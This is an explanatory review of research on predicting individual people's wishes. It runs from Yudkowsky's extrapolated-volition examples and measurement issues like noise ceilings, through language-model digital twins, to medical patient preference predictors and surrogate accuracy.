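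*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (2020) plans an experiment with a useful version of this design. Online workers decide how to allocate bonuses, sometimes hypothetically and sometimes for real. The researchers first train a simple statistical model to predict real choices from hypothetical ones when the workers have no extra information. They then give the model hypothetical choices that workers made with some information, and check its predictions against real choices made with the same information. The model can do well only if the relationship it learned still holds when people know more, so the experiment tests a very small step of the extrapolation that CEV requires.

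Researchers can only correct mistakes they know about, and someone has to decide which facts are relevant. Telling Nadia about the school but not the high crime rate could push her towards the job. The person also has to be willing to listen. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if it is, but would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled. The best forecast for this Fred may be that neither box will satisfy him, and researchers should not force the answer into "A" or "B".

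Fred's hatred of Steve is a harder case still. Fred has made no simple factual error about the world that a researcher could correct, and Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation medium-distance, so a short explanation would not change Fred's mind. None of the five criteria would reliably identify his volition this week.

### Would Nadia agree with the forecast?

The remaining criterion, endorsement, fits what Yudkowsky calls short-distance extrapolations, which the person would readily accept. He thinks that in everyday life a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition any further. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that answer. A system would fail this standard if people mostly rejected its forecasts after hearing the explanation, even if the forecasts were supposedly based on better knowledge than theirs.

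Agreement is less informative. In Wu's experiment, people often justified chatbot answers that they had rejected a moment earlier, and many people recognise themselves in a horoscope written for everybody. A persuasive system might talk Nadia into agreeing. Researchers could test how readily she agrees by including some forecasts written for other participants, without telling her which are which. If she accepts 75% of her own forecasts and 70% of other people's, researchers can learn very little about the system from her agreement.

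A researcher should choose the main criterion before seeing any results, because otherwise the developer can pick the one that gives the best score. For a question that depends on a fact, such as whether the school is open, the best of the five criteria is the answer a person gives after being corrected. The others are useful as checks because they have different weaknesses. A system that predicts Nadia's corrected answer, her decision and her satisfaction a year later is more likely to have learned what she wants than one that predicts only what she will say next week.

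### How high could a predictor score?

Even an excellent predictor will miss some answers if people don't answer consistently. Researchers call the best score that a predictor could be expected to reach the noise ceiling. Suppose people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, a system matches their answers 68% of the time, and guessing the most common answer matches 60%. The developer might divide the system's score by the repeat rate:

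0.68 / 0.80 = 85%

This makes the system sound nearly as good as possible. But by the same calculation, guessing the most common answer gets 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%, without any information about the individual. It is more useful to calculate how much of the possible improvement over that guess the system achieved:

(0.68 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 40%

A developer could truthfully report only the 85%, but most of that figure comes from people being alike. The 40% is the better guide to whether a system knows what Nadia wants, as opposed to what most people want.

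Even 40% may be too generous, because 80% is not necessarily the ceiling. It is the score of a predictor that copies each person's previous answer, which may itself have been a slip. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability q, independently each time. By the same calculation as for the kidney questions,

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80

which gives a q of about 0.89. A predictor that knew everyone's usual answer would be right 89% of the time, and the system would have achieved only 28% of the possible improvement.

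People would also repeat 80% of their answers if they never wavered on 60% of the questions and, in effect, tossed a coin on the other 40%, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. In that case, no predictor could be expected to score more than 80%. With two answers to each question, researchers can only place the ceiling between 80% and 89%. Asking some questions several times would narrow this range.

More answers would also provide a better criterion. If people give their usual answer 89% of the time, the majority of three answers will be the usual one about 96% of the time. But people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to be consistent, so the researchers should space the questions out. They should also report results separately for questions on which people waver. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of how strong a preference is, so a system that does badly only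 on questions people answer almost at random may have missed nothing they care about.

### How noise weakens a correlation

When people give ratings instead of choosing between two options, researchers often report the correlation between the predicted and actual ratings. Inconsistent ratings weaken this correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard formula in 1904:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of predictions × reliability of ratings)

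Reliability here can be estimated by correlating two rounds of the same measurement. A program that always gives the same forecast from the same information has a reliability of 1. If people's ratings have a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect system's forecasts would correlate only 0.80 with them, because 0.80 is the square root of 0.64. If a system's forecasts would correlate 0.75 with perfectly reliable ratings, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60.

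Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed 0.60 by 0.8 to recover the 0.75. But if they underestimate the reliability of the ratings, they will overestimate the system's accuracy. With an estimate of 0.36, the corrected correlation would be 0.60 / 0.6, or 1, and a mediocre predictor would appear perfect. A report should therefore give the uncorrected figure too.

The formula assumes that errors in the forecasts are unrelated to errors in the ratings. If Nadia gives her interview and her ratings on the same afternoon, her mood may affect both and make the correlation too high. Waiting a week between them reduces this problem. The formula also doesn't correct for bias. If people consistently rate flattery highly, their ratings are reliable, but a system that predicts them well may have learned only what flatters them.

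These calculations also treat inconsistency as random, as did earlier work on preference learning that Muehlhauser and Helm describe. They suggest instead that many inconsistent choices come from simpler, habit-driven systems in the brain, and that neuroscience might help predict when this happens. Suppose a man chooses fruit if he has just eaten and a doughnut if he is hungry. If he is hungry half the time and researchers ask him at random moments, two of his answers will match only half the time. A system with data on when he last ate could predict every answer and score far above the supposed ceiling. To predict his volition, it would still have to determine whether he would rather be someone who picks fruit.

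## How accurately can current models predict individual people?

Researchers have built language models that stand in for particular people, often called digital twins. They give a model information about someone, such as an interview transcript, ask it to answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Most of these tests use survey questions, so they usually check predictions against the easiest of the five criteria in Nadia's example, which is what the person says when a researcher asks.

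### Two-hour interviews with a thousand people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for roughly two hours about their life story, family, work and views on current issues. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

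The main result in 2024 was that simulations built from the interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the equivalent figure at about 70% for simulations given only demographic facts. Ratios like these overstate how well a predictor captures individuals, because they include credit for answers that most people share. A later revision of the paper, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives the figures needed to calculate how much of the possible improvement over guessing the most common answer each method achieved.

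| Information about the person | Answers matched | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

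Guessing the most common answer would score 75% by the method behind the 85%, and demographics added almost nothing to that guess. But an interview closed half of the remaining gap, which is good evidence that a model can learn something about a particular person. The model doesn't need the whole interview, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

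Some of this success came from answers stated in the interview transcripts, and some came from inference. Park and colleagues had removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

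Predictions were much less accurate for the games, in which players decided, for instance, how much money to share with or entrust to another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on both the interview and the survey missed by 0.29 on average. Predictions from demographics missed by 0.27, and giving everyone the average choice missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original choices by 0.21, so better predictions were possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is involved.

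Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

### How can a guess about nobody beat a digital twin?

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building and testing twins. A sample of 2,058 Americans spent about 2.4 hours each answering 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and finances. The researchers held back 88 questions, which came from classic experiments on judgement and a study of whether people would buy products at various prices. They then gave a model each person's other answers and asked it to predict these 88.

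Near misses earned partial credit. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 83%. The twins scored 71.7%, random answers 59.2%, and people's own repeated answers 81.7%. The twins were therefore 88% as accurate as the people themselves.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) later reconstructed this test in *Item-Mean Surrogates* and added a baseline that used no information about the individual. For each question, the baseline predicted the average answer of the other participants. It scored 75.6%, compared with 72.7% for the twins. It also beat language models on three other datasets.

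For example, suppose four people rate how much they would like to live abroad, from 0 to 10, and three methods predict their ratings.

| | Actual rating | System A | System B | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tom | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Luis | 7 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Grace | 9 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Average rating | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | None |
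| Average error | – | 4 | 2 | 3 |

System A predicts the population's average and full spread of ratings perfectly, but it assigns the four correct ratings to the wrong people. If asked which of two people would be keener to move, it would be right half the time. System B ranks everyone correctly but overestimates how many people want to leave. Predicting the average for everyone produces smaller errors than System A does, but it doesn't distinguish between people.

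A system can match a population without records of any individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports this result for European opinion surveys. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. That could be very useful to a government planning a policy, but it would not help a friend choose a box for Fred.

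A third achievement, forecasting one person's answer to a new kind of question, is harder than ranking people on a familiar one because the ranking can change between questions. Grace may be the keenest of the four to live abroad and the least keen to change jobs. Researchers can easily overestimate this ability by correlating one person's answers to many questions with the predictions. Nearly everyone would rather have a holiday than a root canal, so a model that makes the same predictions for everyone can appear accurate for each person. Something similar may have happened with the personality test in Park and colleagues' study. Simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores, but their average error was the same as that of predicting the average score for everyone.

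### New questions for the same people

In the largest test of twins, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from Toubia's dataset. They measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or apply for a particular job. Each twin received all of its person's earlier answers, and the researchers also had the same model, GPT-4.1, answer with less information. The correlations in the table compare different people's answers to the same question, so they mostly reflect whether the model can tell people apart.

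| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model two and a half hours of a person's answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over giving it their demographics, a difference that could be due to chance. The answers did help the model rank people, but the correlation was 0.197, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them. Even a model with no information about the participants has a correlation above zero, because some of them saw different versions of a question. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

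The twins might have done badly because people's answers are mostly noise. Ahn and colleagues tested this with 49 questions from Toubia's dataset that participants answered twice, about four weeks apart. They divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average for the question + the person's general tendency + the person's reaction to this question + noise

People's general tendency to rate everything higher or lower made up only 6.4% of the variation around the question averages. Noise, the part that changed between the two occasions, made up 38.8%. The remaining 54.8% was stable reactions to particular questions. A value learner most needs to predict these reactions, because it can't infer much about whether Grace wants to live abroad from her generally high ratings.

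The language model captured about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%, so most of what the twins missed was real information about the person. The twins did pick up a little of it, since their predictions in the new studies explained 4.4% of individual variation, but almost none when Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned each person's predictions to someone else.

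These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations were clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. A newer model may explain part of the difference, but a likelier explanation is that Park and colleagues gave their model information more closely related to the questions. They predicted each person's answers to a social survey from that person's other answers to the survey and from an interview about similar subjects. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Toubia's dataset. On ten questions about support for government policies, the model's predictions of people's particular reactions accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people. On 29 other questions they accounted for only 0.4%, although people's reactions to those were nearly as stable.

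The records also contained information that the model didn't use. From the same records, a simple statistical formula explained 15% of the individual variation in Toubia's dataset, while the language model explained 5%. The comparison is uneven because the formula learned from other people's answers to the questions it was predicting. But a developer who can collect such answers should try the formula before paying for a digital twin.

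### Training models on human behaviour

Chatbot developers train models to be helpful, not to imitate people's choices, so a model trained for imitation might predict better. In the best-known attempt, *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on choice-by-choice written records of psychology experiments. They present the result as a foundation model of human cognition. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from existing panel surveys, reports that the training data covered over 60,000 participants, 10 million choices and 160 experiments.

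Centaur's training modestly improves its predictions in experiments it has not seen. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues found that it fitted people's responses on new tasks better than the original model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. But when Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build twins for their own studies, the results were worse than with GPT-4.1, possibly because the underlying Llama model is weaker or because their questions had an unfamiliar format. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating Centaur as an account of how people think, though a value learner could use good predictions without such an account.

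The 2026 study introduced a larger collection of experiments called Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The researchers tested whether models predicted a participant's responses better when given details such as the person's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. Across models, the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. One possible reason is that many responses, such as judging whether "seaplane" is a word, have little to do with someone's biography. The transcripts also include the person's earlier responses in the same session, which may be more useful than knowing their age.

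Binz and colleagues also found that the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. The drop was 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. In the Qwen family of models, the drop grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The chatbots that people ask for advice may therefore be worse at predicting what people will do than the base models they are built from.

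A newer model, Chiron, learned from questionnaires, personal writing and the published results of experiments. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, tested it on 4,767 cases in 29 areas, mostly questionnaires. Its average accuracy was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. This is a large gain, but comparing language models with each other can't show whether any of them does better than always guessing the most common answer. Chiron also outperformed these models in four areas left out of part of its training, but all four were questionnaires about personality or career interests, which were not very new to a model trained on 19 other sets of surveys.

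Training can also improve results on familiar questions without helping on new ones. Ahn and colleagues examined a model trained on 170 social science studies. One version explained 7.6% of the variation between individuals in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies not used in its training. An ordinary small chatbot model explained 1.5% and 1.8%, respectively.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

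Simulated people tend to resemble each other too much. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), which tested models on records of what people do online, also found that simulated users had far less distinct habits than real users.

Adding variety doesn't solve this by itself, as System A's predictions show. Further training on people's answers raised the spread of one set of twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But Ahn and colleagues found that the same training left the twins capturing less than half as much of each person's particular reactions as before.

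The models also stereotype people. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, Peng and colleagues' twins differed by an average of 0.132 from simulations given only a person's demographics, and by 0.252 from the person. A twin of a 60-year-old churchgoing Republican might therefore answer much like a typical one, even if the person's other answers were unusual. Park and colleagues found that richer information could overcome this. Their simulations based on both interviews and surveys agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the stereotype.

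Models also predict more sensible answers than people give. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins' answers were refusals. This matters a great deal for value learning, because if a system improves people's answers without flagging the change, we can't tell whether it is predicting what they want or extrapolating what they would want if they thought more clearly. Nobody had asked the twins to correct the participants' reasoning, and nothing in the experiment shows that these people would have changed their minds.

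Models may also do well because they have read about the test. Digital twins strongly reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option in a famous version of the experiment, but not at all in a new version that Peng and colleagues devised. Political polls show a similar pattern. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated voters came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from Verasight, a survey company that would lose business if simulations replaced respondents, but its findings fit the evidence from the default experiments.

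Twins are less accurate for some groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Such gaps may arise partly because some groups answer less consistently than others. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions based on demographics were 6.9 percentage points more accurate for the best predicted level of education than for the worst. With interviews and surveys, the gap fell to 2.7 points, below the 3.5-point gap in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. Both studies recruited only Americans, so neither shows how well the methods work elsewhere.

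### Which information helps most?

In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and survey answers were equally useful overall, but interviews worked better for predicting people's background, work, religion and wellbeing, while surveys worked better for their attitudes. Using both raised accuracy by about three points over using either alone. A developer who can collect only one should probably choose whichever is closer to what the system must predict.

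Predictions based on writing that people produced for other purposes are less reliable. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Most predictions were close to what the model would have predicted for anyone, although GPT-4 did better on some traits. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) used collections of personal text to predict which quiz questions each participant would get right. The predictions were less accurate than always guessing the more common result.

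Records of behaviour can reveal habits that people might not think to mention. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a system that learned from people's use of their computers and predicted what they would do next. Its first attempt was close enough to count as correct 17.1% of the time, and at least one of 20 attempts was close enough 36.3% of the time. The task is hard because someone at a computer can do thousands of things. The system's attempts agreed with each other more when they were accurate, so disagreement between them gave some indication that a prediction was unreliable.

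Past choices can also be a better guide than self-descriptions. *DRACULA* (2026) tested whether models could predict which actions people wanted an AI research assistant to take. At first, leading models did little better than a coin toss. A record of the user's earlier selections improved predictions more than the user's self-description did. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) found that, with one model, descriptions inferred from shoppers' behaviour predicted their next click or search about 50% better than the descriptions supplied with the dataset. That study had only 15 users, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

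In *Before You Say It* (2026), researchers recorded people's everyday conversations, identified patterns in how each person spoke, and used them to predict what that person would say. An AI judge gave the predictions an average score of 0.597. The researchers also tested predictions made with another participant's patterns, a control that other studies should copy. The score fell to 0.460, almost the same as with no personal information (0.463), so the patterns helped because they belonged to the right person.

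Models seem to give too much weight to what people say when it conflicts with what they do. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), 42 Chinese university students talked and played short games with AI agents, and eight models predicted their decisions from the conversation and the students' past behaviour. The models overestimated how often students would do as they had said. People make the same mistake about themselves, as Epley and Dunning's students did with the daffodils. The models might do better with a record of how often each student had kept their word.

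### Answers, actions and wants

The table sorts 16 studies by what they tried to predict about individuals.

| Predicted | Studies |
|---|---|
| Only or mainly answers to surveys, questionnaires or tests (7) | Toubia and colleagues; Peng and colleagues; Ahn and colleagues; Ye and colleagues; *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*; *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*; *Synthetic Personalities* |
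| Responses or choices in experiments (4) | Park and colleagues, who also predicted survey answers; Binz and colleagues on Centaur; Binz and colleagues on Psych-201; *Words or Deeds?* |
| Everyday behaviour (4) | *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*; *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*; *Before You Say It*; *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* |
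| What people wanted an AI assistant to do (1) | *DRACULA* |
| What people wanted after correction or reflection (0) | None |

Eight of the 16 studies predict actions, but four of these use experimental tasks, and most of the everyday actions in the others are small ones such as clicks. Few people would say that a click expresses a considered wish. The survey studies cover more important matters, but some of their questions are about intentions, which people often fail to carry out.

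*DRACULA* comes closest to predicting wants, since people chose what they would like an assistant to do for them. But those choices could rest on mistakes, just as Fred's choice of box A did. None of the 16 tests compared a prediction with what someone wanted after learning that they had been wrong. Adding this comparison to studies that already question participants twice would take fairly little extra work. People have more experience predicting serious wishes in medicine, where doctors and relatives often have to judge what treatment a patient would want when the patient can no longer say.

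## What has medicine learned from predicting patients' wishes?

When a patient is too ill to speak, doctors already act on predictions of what the patient would want. Suppose Ruth, who is 78, has had a severe stroke and can't breathe without a machine. Most US states direct her doctors to a surrogate, either someone Ruth named in advance or her closest relative. Her surrogate is her son Daniel. He has to make the decision Ruth would have made, even if he would want something different for himself. This standard is called substituted judgment.

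Ruth could have left written instructions, known as an advance directive. But most people never write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), and existing directives often don't cover what happens to the patient.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors should follow that decision. Researchers have studied the factual question since at least the 1990s by testing surrogates like Daniel.

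### How well do relatives predict?

Ruth can no longer say what she wants, so researchers can't check a surrogate's predictions against her answers. Instead, they test surrogates on patients who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness, ask the patient which treatments they would want, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma on a breathing machine, and after a few months they are unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops.

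*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment wishes, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and almost 20,000 predictions. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't make predictions more accurate.

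The evidence is mixed on whether conversations with patients help surrogates predict their wishes. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists a 1994 study that linked prior discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. In another study, from 1997, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites evidence that conversations make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, without making their guesses more accurate.

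An accuracy of 68% is also hard to judge without knowing how often patients agree with each other. A later study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. The table compares the surrogates' accuracy with that of always guessing the answer most patients gave.

| Choice | Surrogates | Guessing the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
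| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Surrogates did slightly worse than the simple guess every time. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, ranged from 0.18 for the choice between the drug and nothing to −0.02 for a fourth choice, about a different type of trial. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) claims that surrogates in general are no more reliable than chance. The 2006 review doesn't show that, but the stroke results come close to showing it.

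One reason people who know a patient well predict the patient's wishes so badly may be that they think about what would be good for the patient instead of what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, and a review that found better predictions when researchers specifically told relatives to use substituted judgment. Daniel may know that his mother dreads nursing homes and still say she would want treatment, because he thinks she would eventually be happy in one. He may also not realise that he is guessing. In a study of African-American dialysis patients, surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they and the patients agreed about the goals of care.

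### Do patients keep the same wishes?

Some apparent errors by surrogates may come from patients changing their minds. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about treatment more than once. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarises the result by saying that preferences were stable for most patients but changed unpredictably for about 30%.

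The 30% is the share of people who changed their minds, and someone who changes their mind about a feeding tube may give the same answer as before about everything else. The figure therefore doesn't rule out predicting more than 70% of answers correctly. But because people do change their minds, an old answer is a poor standard for judging a prediction.

More data also can't settle whether a system should predict what patients wanted when they were last able to decide or what they would want now if they could think about it. Suppose Ruth said at 65 that she would never want a feeding tube, and at 77, after years of illness, that she might. Substituted judgment favours the later answer, because it aims at what she wanted when she was last able to decide. But she might have changed her mind again after the stroke if she had been able to think about it. A system could perfectly predict what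 Ruth had wanted for herself before the stroke and still be wrong about what she would want after it.

### Predicting from other patients

If relatives predict a patient's wishes no better than a guess based on what most people want, doctors could try using that guess instead. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) builds a crude rule from existing opinion surveys. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other research suggested that many Americans would want life-saving treatment for even a 1% chance of an acceptable life. The rule therefore predicts that patients want treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise.

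The researchers applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Surrogates scored higher here than in the 2006 review, probably because the scenarios were easier. The researchers had to use judgement in applying the rule, since many scenarios gave the odds only in words such as "unlikely". But the rule used no information about the individual patient, so knowing the patient personally appears not to have made surrogates any more accurate than the rule.

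In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would survey a large population about their background, health, values, relevant experiences and choices in imaginary medical situations. When Ruth arrived in hospital, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition. The predictor would then use the answers of similar people to estimate the probability that she would want a particular treatment. For example, it might estimate that 80% of people like her would refuse the breathing machine.

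Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first predictor of patients' wishes to use machine learning. Using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing, they predicted whether each person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest.

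The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners. The comparison with partners is the most convincing part of this result, because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret without knowing how often a guess of the majority's answer would have been right. The test also covered only one decision in one country, and Daniel may have to make a dozen different decisions.

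### Predicting from the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4. It would be a language model trained further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, questionnaires and recorded conversations with doctors. Daniel could ask it whether Ruth would want the breathing machine, and it would give a prediction and possible reasons for it.

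Nobody has yet completed and formally tested a P4, as its inventors acknowledge in a later review, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). They describe the Swiss models as an encouraging early version, although those models used different methods. They also cite a study in which existing language models gave medically reasonable recommendations from simulated clinical notes and descriptions of patients' values. That study is evidence that a model can apply values it is given, but not that it can infer them from someone's emails.

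The review is less careful when it suggests that an AI could interview patients, as in Park and colleagues' study, and that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. The 85% is relative to how consistently people gave the same answers themselves. The simulations' raw accuracy was about the same as the surrogates' 68%, and they predicted answers to a social survey, not treatment decisions. Rid, Wendler and the P4's inventors all helped write the review, and one of its authors owns the company Patient Preference Predictors, which is a reason to want independent tests before accepting their optimism.

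*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that if Ruth's records state what she wanted, doctors can read them, and if they don't, the P4 has no basis for a prediction. This leaves out cases where the records don't state her wishes but do contain evidence of them, which may be the most common. For example, Ruth may never have mentioned breathing machines but may have written for years about her sister's last months in a nursing home. Models could often infer survey answers from this kind of indirect evidence in Park and colleagues' interviews, but researchers would have to test whether they can do the same for wishes about medical treatment.

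### Does a statistical guess respect the patient?

Suppose 80% of women of Ruth's age and religion would refuse the machine, and a predictor therefore predicts that she would too. Many philosophers think that acting on this prediction, even if it is correct, fails to respect her autonomy, her right to run her own life. Ruth may have her own reasons, which the prediction doesn't take into account. The P4 is meant to answer this objection by using information about Ruth herself.

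I think the reply works only in part, and it would be clearer to separate two things that the word "personal" covers.

Data from Ruth may not reflect her reasons. If people who write short emails tended to refuse breathing machines, a model could use the length of Ruth's emails to predict that she would refuse one, and her values would play no part in the prediction.

Asking people in advance is a better answer. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a relative or a predictor to guide their treatment. If Ruth had chosen the predictor, knowing how it worked, using it would respect a decision she actually made. Advance directives don't help the many people who never write one.

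In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024), who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, object that language models lack the understanding of a patient's reasons that comes from sharing the patient's life. They also worry that a P4 could fall back on the views most common in its original training data. According to the 2026 review, however, relatives often lack this understanding too. The 2019 study of life stories supports this, since surrogates were also poor at predicting how patients would tell their own life stories. The worry about common views is harder to dismiss, because Peng and colleagues' digital twins strongly resembled stereotypes. Earp and colleagues say that developers can adjust how much a model relies on the patient's own data, but concede that only testing will show whether this works.

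A P4 could also give Daniel reasons to consider. In the review's example, it cites a 1990 email in which a patient named John wrote that he would never want to live without being able to communicate, as a friend's father had after a stroke. Daniel could look up such an email and decide how seriously to take it. He should be more suspicious of a reason he can't trace to anything Ruth wrote, because a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced the prediction.

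### Would a predictor push families aside?

Critics fear that relatives will find it hard to reject a numerical prediction. If the system gives an 80% chance that Ruth would refuse treatment, Daniel may feel he has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that using the system should be optional, that people should remain responsible for the decision, and that families already have to justify their views when they disagree with doctors. One of the review's anonymous referees was not persuaded and warned that surrogates might feel obliged to use even an optional system.

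Surrogates seem fairly open to using a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients, and 21 of them supported using one. But they wanted to keep control of the decision, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The other five would not have used one, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests instead of trying to predict the patient's choice.

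A predictor might also ease the strain on families. According to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*, a review of 40 studies found that at least a third of surrogates suffered stress, guilt or doubt about their decisions. Knowing which treatment the patient would have wanted was what helped most often. It is unclear whether a probability from a computer would give the same comfort, and a prediction that contradicted Daniel's own view could make him feel worse.

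### What should the system learn to predict?

A post on a BMJ blog describes how the question of what to predict delayed a project on resuscitation decisions. The developers could have trained their system on the instruction in each patient's record, on what the patient would have wanted, on what patient and doctor would have agreed after discussion, or on whether staff would attempt resuscitation. Some of these are much easier to collect from hospital records than others, and the easy ones may be poor evidence of what patients want.

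*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which the care patients said they wanted matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. A system trained on those orders could predict them accurately and still be wrong about what most of the patients said they wanted.

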